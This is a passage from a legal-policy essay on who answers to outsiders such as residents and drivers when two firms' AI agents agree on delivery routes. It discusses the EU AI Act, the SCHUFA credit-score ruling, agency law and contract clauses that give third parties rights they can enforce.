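South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines affected persons as people whose life, physical safety or basic rights an AI product or service significantly affects. Under the act, they should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind the system's results, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. The definition applies even if nobody used the person's data or made a decision about her, so it might cover a resident whose health suffers from lack of sleep. But the provision on explanations is among the law's general principles, and it isn't obvious how she would enforce it.

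Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making gives people more definite rights but applies much more narrowly. Federal departments that use automated systems for administrative decisions must give notice, explain the decisions and tell people how to challenge them. The directive doesn't cover private companies such as the two delivery firms. Neither rule lets affected people block a system.

### Who answers when several agents decide

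*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) loosely summarises the AI Act's terms by saying that providers make AI systems and deployers use them. More exactly, a deployer uses a system "under its authority" for something other than a personal, non-professional activity. Each delivery firm therefore deploys its own agent, while a resident who has an agent speak for her at home isn't a deployer. It is much less clear who deploys the agreement. A regulator could try to treat the two agents as one system with two deployers, but neither firm has authority over the other's agent.

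Under Article 25, a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns another system into one, can become a provider itself. As amended by the Omnibus, the article also requires the original provider to share documentation and known failure modes and to give technical access, unless that provider clearly ruled out high-risk use. *Mind The Gap* (2026) therefore seems to go too far in arguing that the division between provider and deployer collapses once a firm takes an openly available model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database.

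But these duties apply along the supply chain, and Firm A and Firm B don't supply each other with anything. Their agents meet and make a deal, and Article 25 has no duty that covers this. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the wider difficulty as a problem of many hands, in which responsibility is spread over many parties and disclosure by providers doesn't make up for it.

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini and Smith (2026) propose that providers first list all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. This is close to following each agent's outputs until they reach people, and it would at least record that the two firms' agents deal with each other. Nannini and Smith also conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. On this view, a firm with a high-risk agent couldn't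 excuse itself by saying that nobody knows how the agent came to agree to something.

### Which step is the decision?

The SCHUFA case involved only two organisations, but the same difficulty arises with agents. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her her data and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

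The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a loan to applicants with low scores. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain the result, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA reached the score. The judgment came more than five years after OQ's complaint of October 2018.

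Suppose a driver stops getting shifts. A staffing company's agent has rated her reliability, an insurer's agent has quoted a price for covering her, and Firm A's agent has picked someone else. If Firm A's agent rejects 95 of every 100 drivers with a low rating, the rating resembles SCHUFA's score, and she can ask the staffing company to explain and reconsider it. If the agent rejects only 40, the rating may be just one of several influences, and Firm A's choice is then the decision. But Firm A may not know why her rating was low. The gap that the court tried to close can reopen when several agents each contribute a little to a decision.

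An investigator could test this by rerunning Firm A's agent with a better rating and everything else unchanged. If the driver gets her shifts in the rerun, the staffing company bears some responsibility. The test requires access to the agent, so Firm A should keep a version that others can rerun.

### Whom an outsider can ask or sue

| Invented complaint | Whom to turn to | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
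| A driver loses shifts after a low rating | The staffing company and Firm A, under the GDPR | Showing that the rating decided the matter |
| A driver objects to being tracked | The works council, if there is one | Self-employed drivers have none |
| A resident can't sleep | The city, or each firm in a claim over noise | Showing that the noise is unlawful and whose trucks caused it |
| A household on the next street gets diverted cars | The city | The navigation company only gave advice, and the drivers are strangers |

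The residents can complain about the trucks without a law on AI, because the noise is the same whether a person or an AI planned the route. They can ask the city to restrict night traffic, and in many countries they can sue over excessive noise. But each firm may stay within the noise limits on its own and blame the other for the excess.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that, as of mid-2026, no major jurisdiction had passed a law directly addressing liability for agents' autonomous actions. It advises companies to assume that the deployer is liable unless a contract allocates liability differently. A contract between the two firms can settle which of them ultimately pays, but it generally can't remove a resident's claim against either.

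Anyone who believes that a firm has broken the AI Act may also complain to the national authority under Article 85. Two cooperating agents may have different supervisors. Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office generally supervises an agent's maker if the same company or group also developed the model inside it. National authorities supervise most other makers, as well as deployers outside the group. Any fine the AI Office imposes goes to the EU's general budget. A successful complaint may stop a practice, but it doesn't compensate the person harmed.

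### Why agency law favours principals

Agency law governs people who act for others (their principals), such as brokers and company representatives. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard American definition, which requires both sides to agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. An AI agent isn't a legal person and can't give such consent, so agency law applies to it at most by analogy. Kolt uses it to identify problems such as an agent knowing more than its principal, exceeding its authority or serving someone else's interests.

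All of these are dangers to the principal. An agent owes its principal loyalty, obedience and care because the two have chosen to work together and can set the terms, and it owes far less to people who never hired it. This is reasonable, because an agent with equal duties to both sides of a dispute would have to fail one of them, and the residents' own agent should be loyal to the residents. But it also means that the agents that agreed on the night route fully met their duties. The duty of confidentiality even works against outsiders, because it forbids an agent to warn the residents about its principal's plans.

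Agency law gives third parties some protection. Someone who makes a deal with an agent can hold the principal to it if the principal made the agent appear to have authority. This helps Firm B on the invented street. Principals must often also pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, but this would help the residents only if they could show that sending the trucks was a wrong. A human agent has a reason to refuse unlawful instructions because she may have to pay damages herself if she breaks the law, whereas an AI agent has no money to lose.

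Kolt doubts that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions faster than people can follow. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support inclusivity, visibility and liability.

Part of that infrastructure may already exist in contract law. In Germany and several other countries, two parties can write a contract that gives a third person a right she can enforce. The firms could therefore promise each other that no truck will use the street between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and state that any resident may sue either firm if a truck does. Residents would then have a clear rule to enforce, without having to establish which agent proposed what. A city could require such a clause before it lets the firms use a shared depot on public land.
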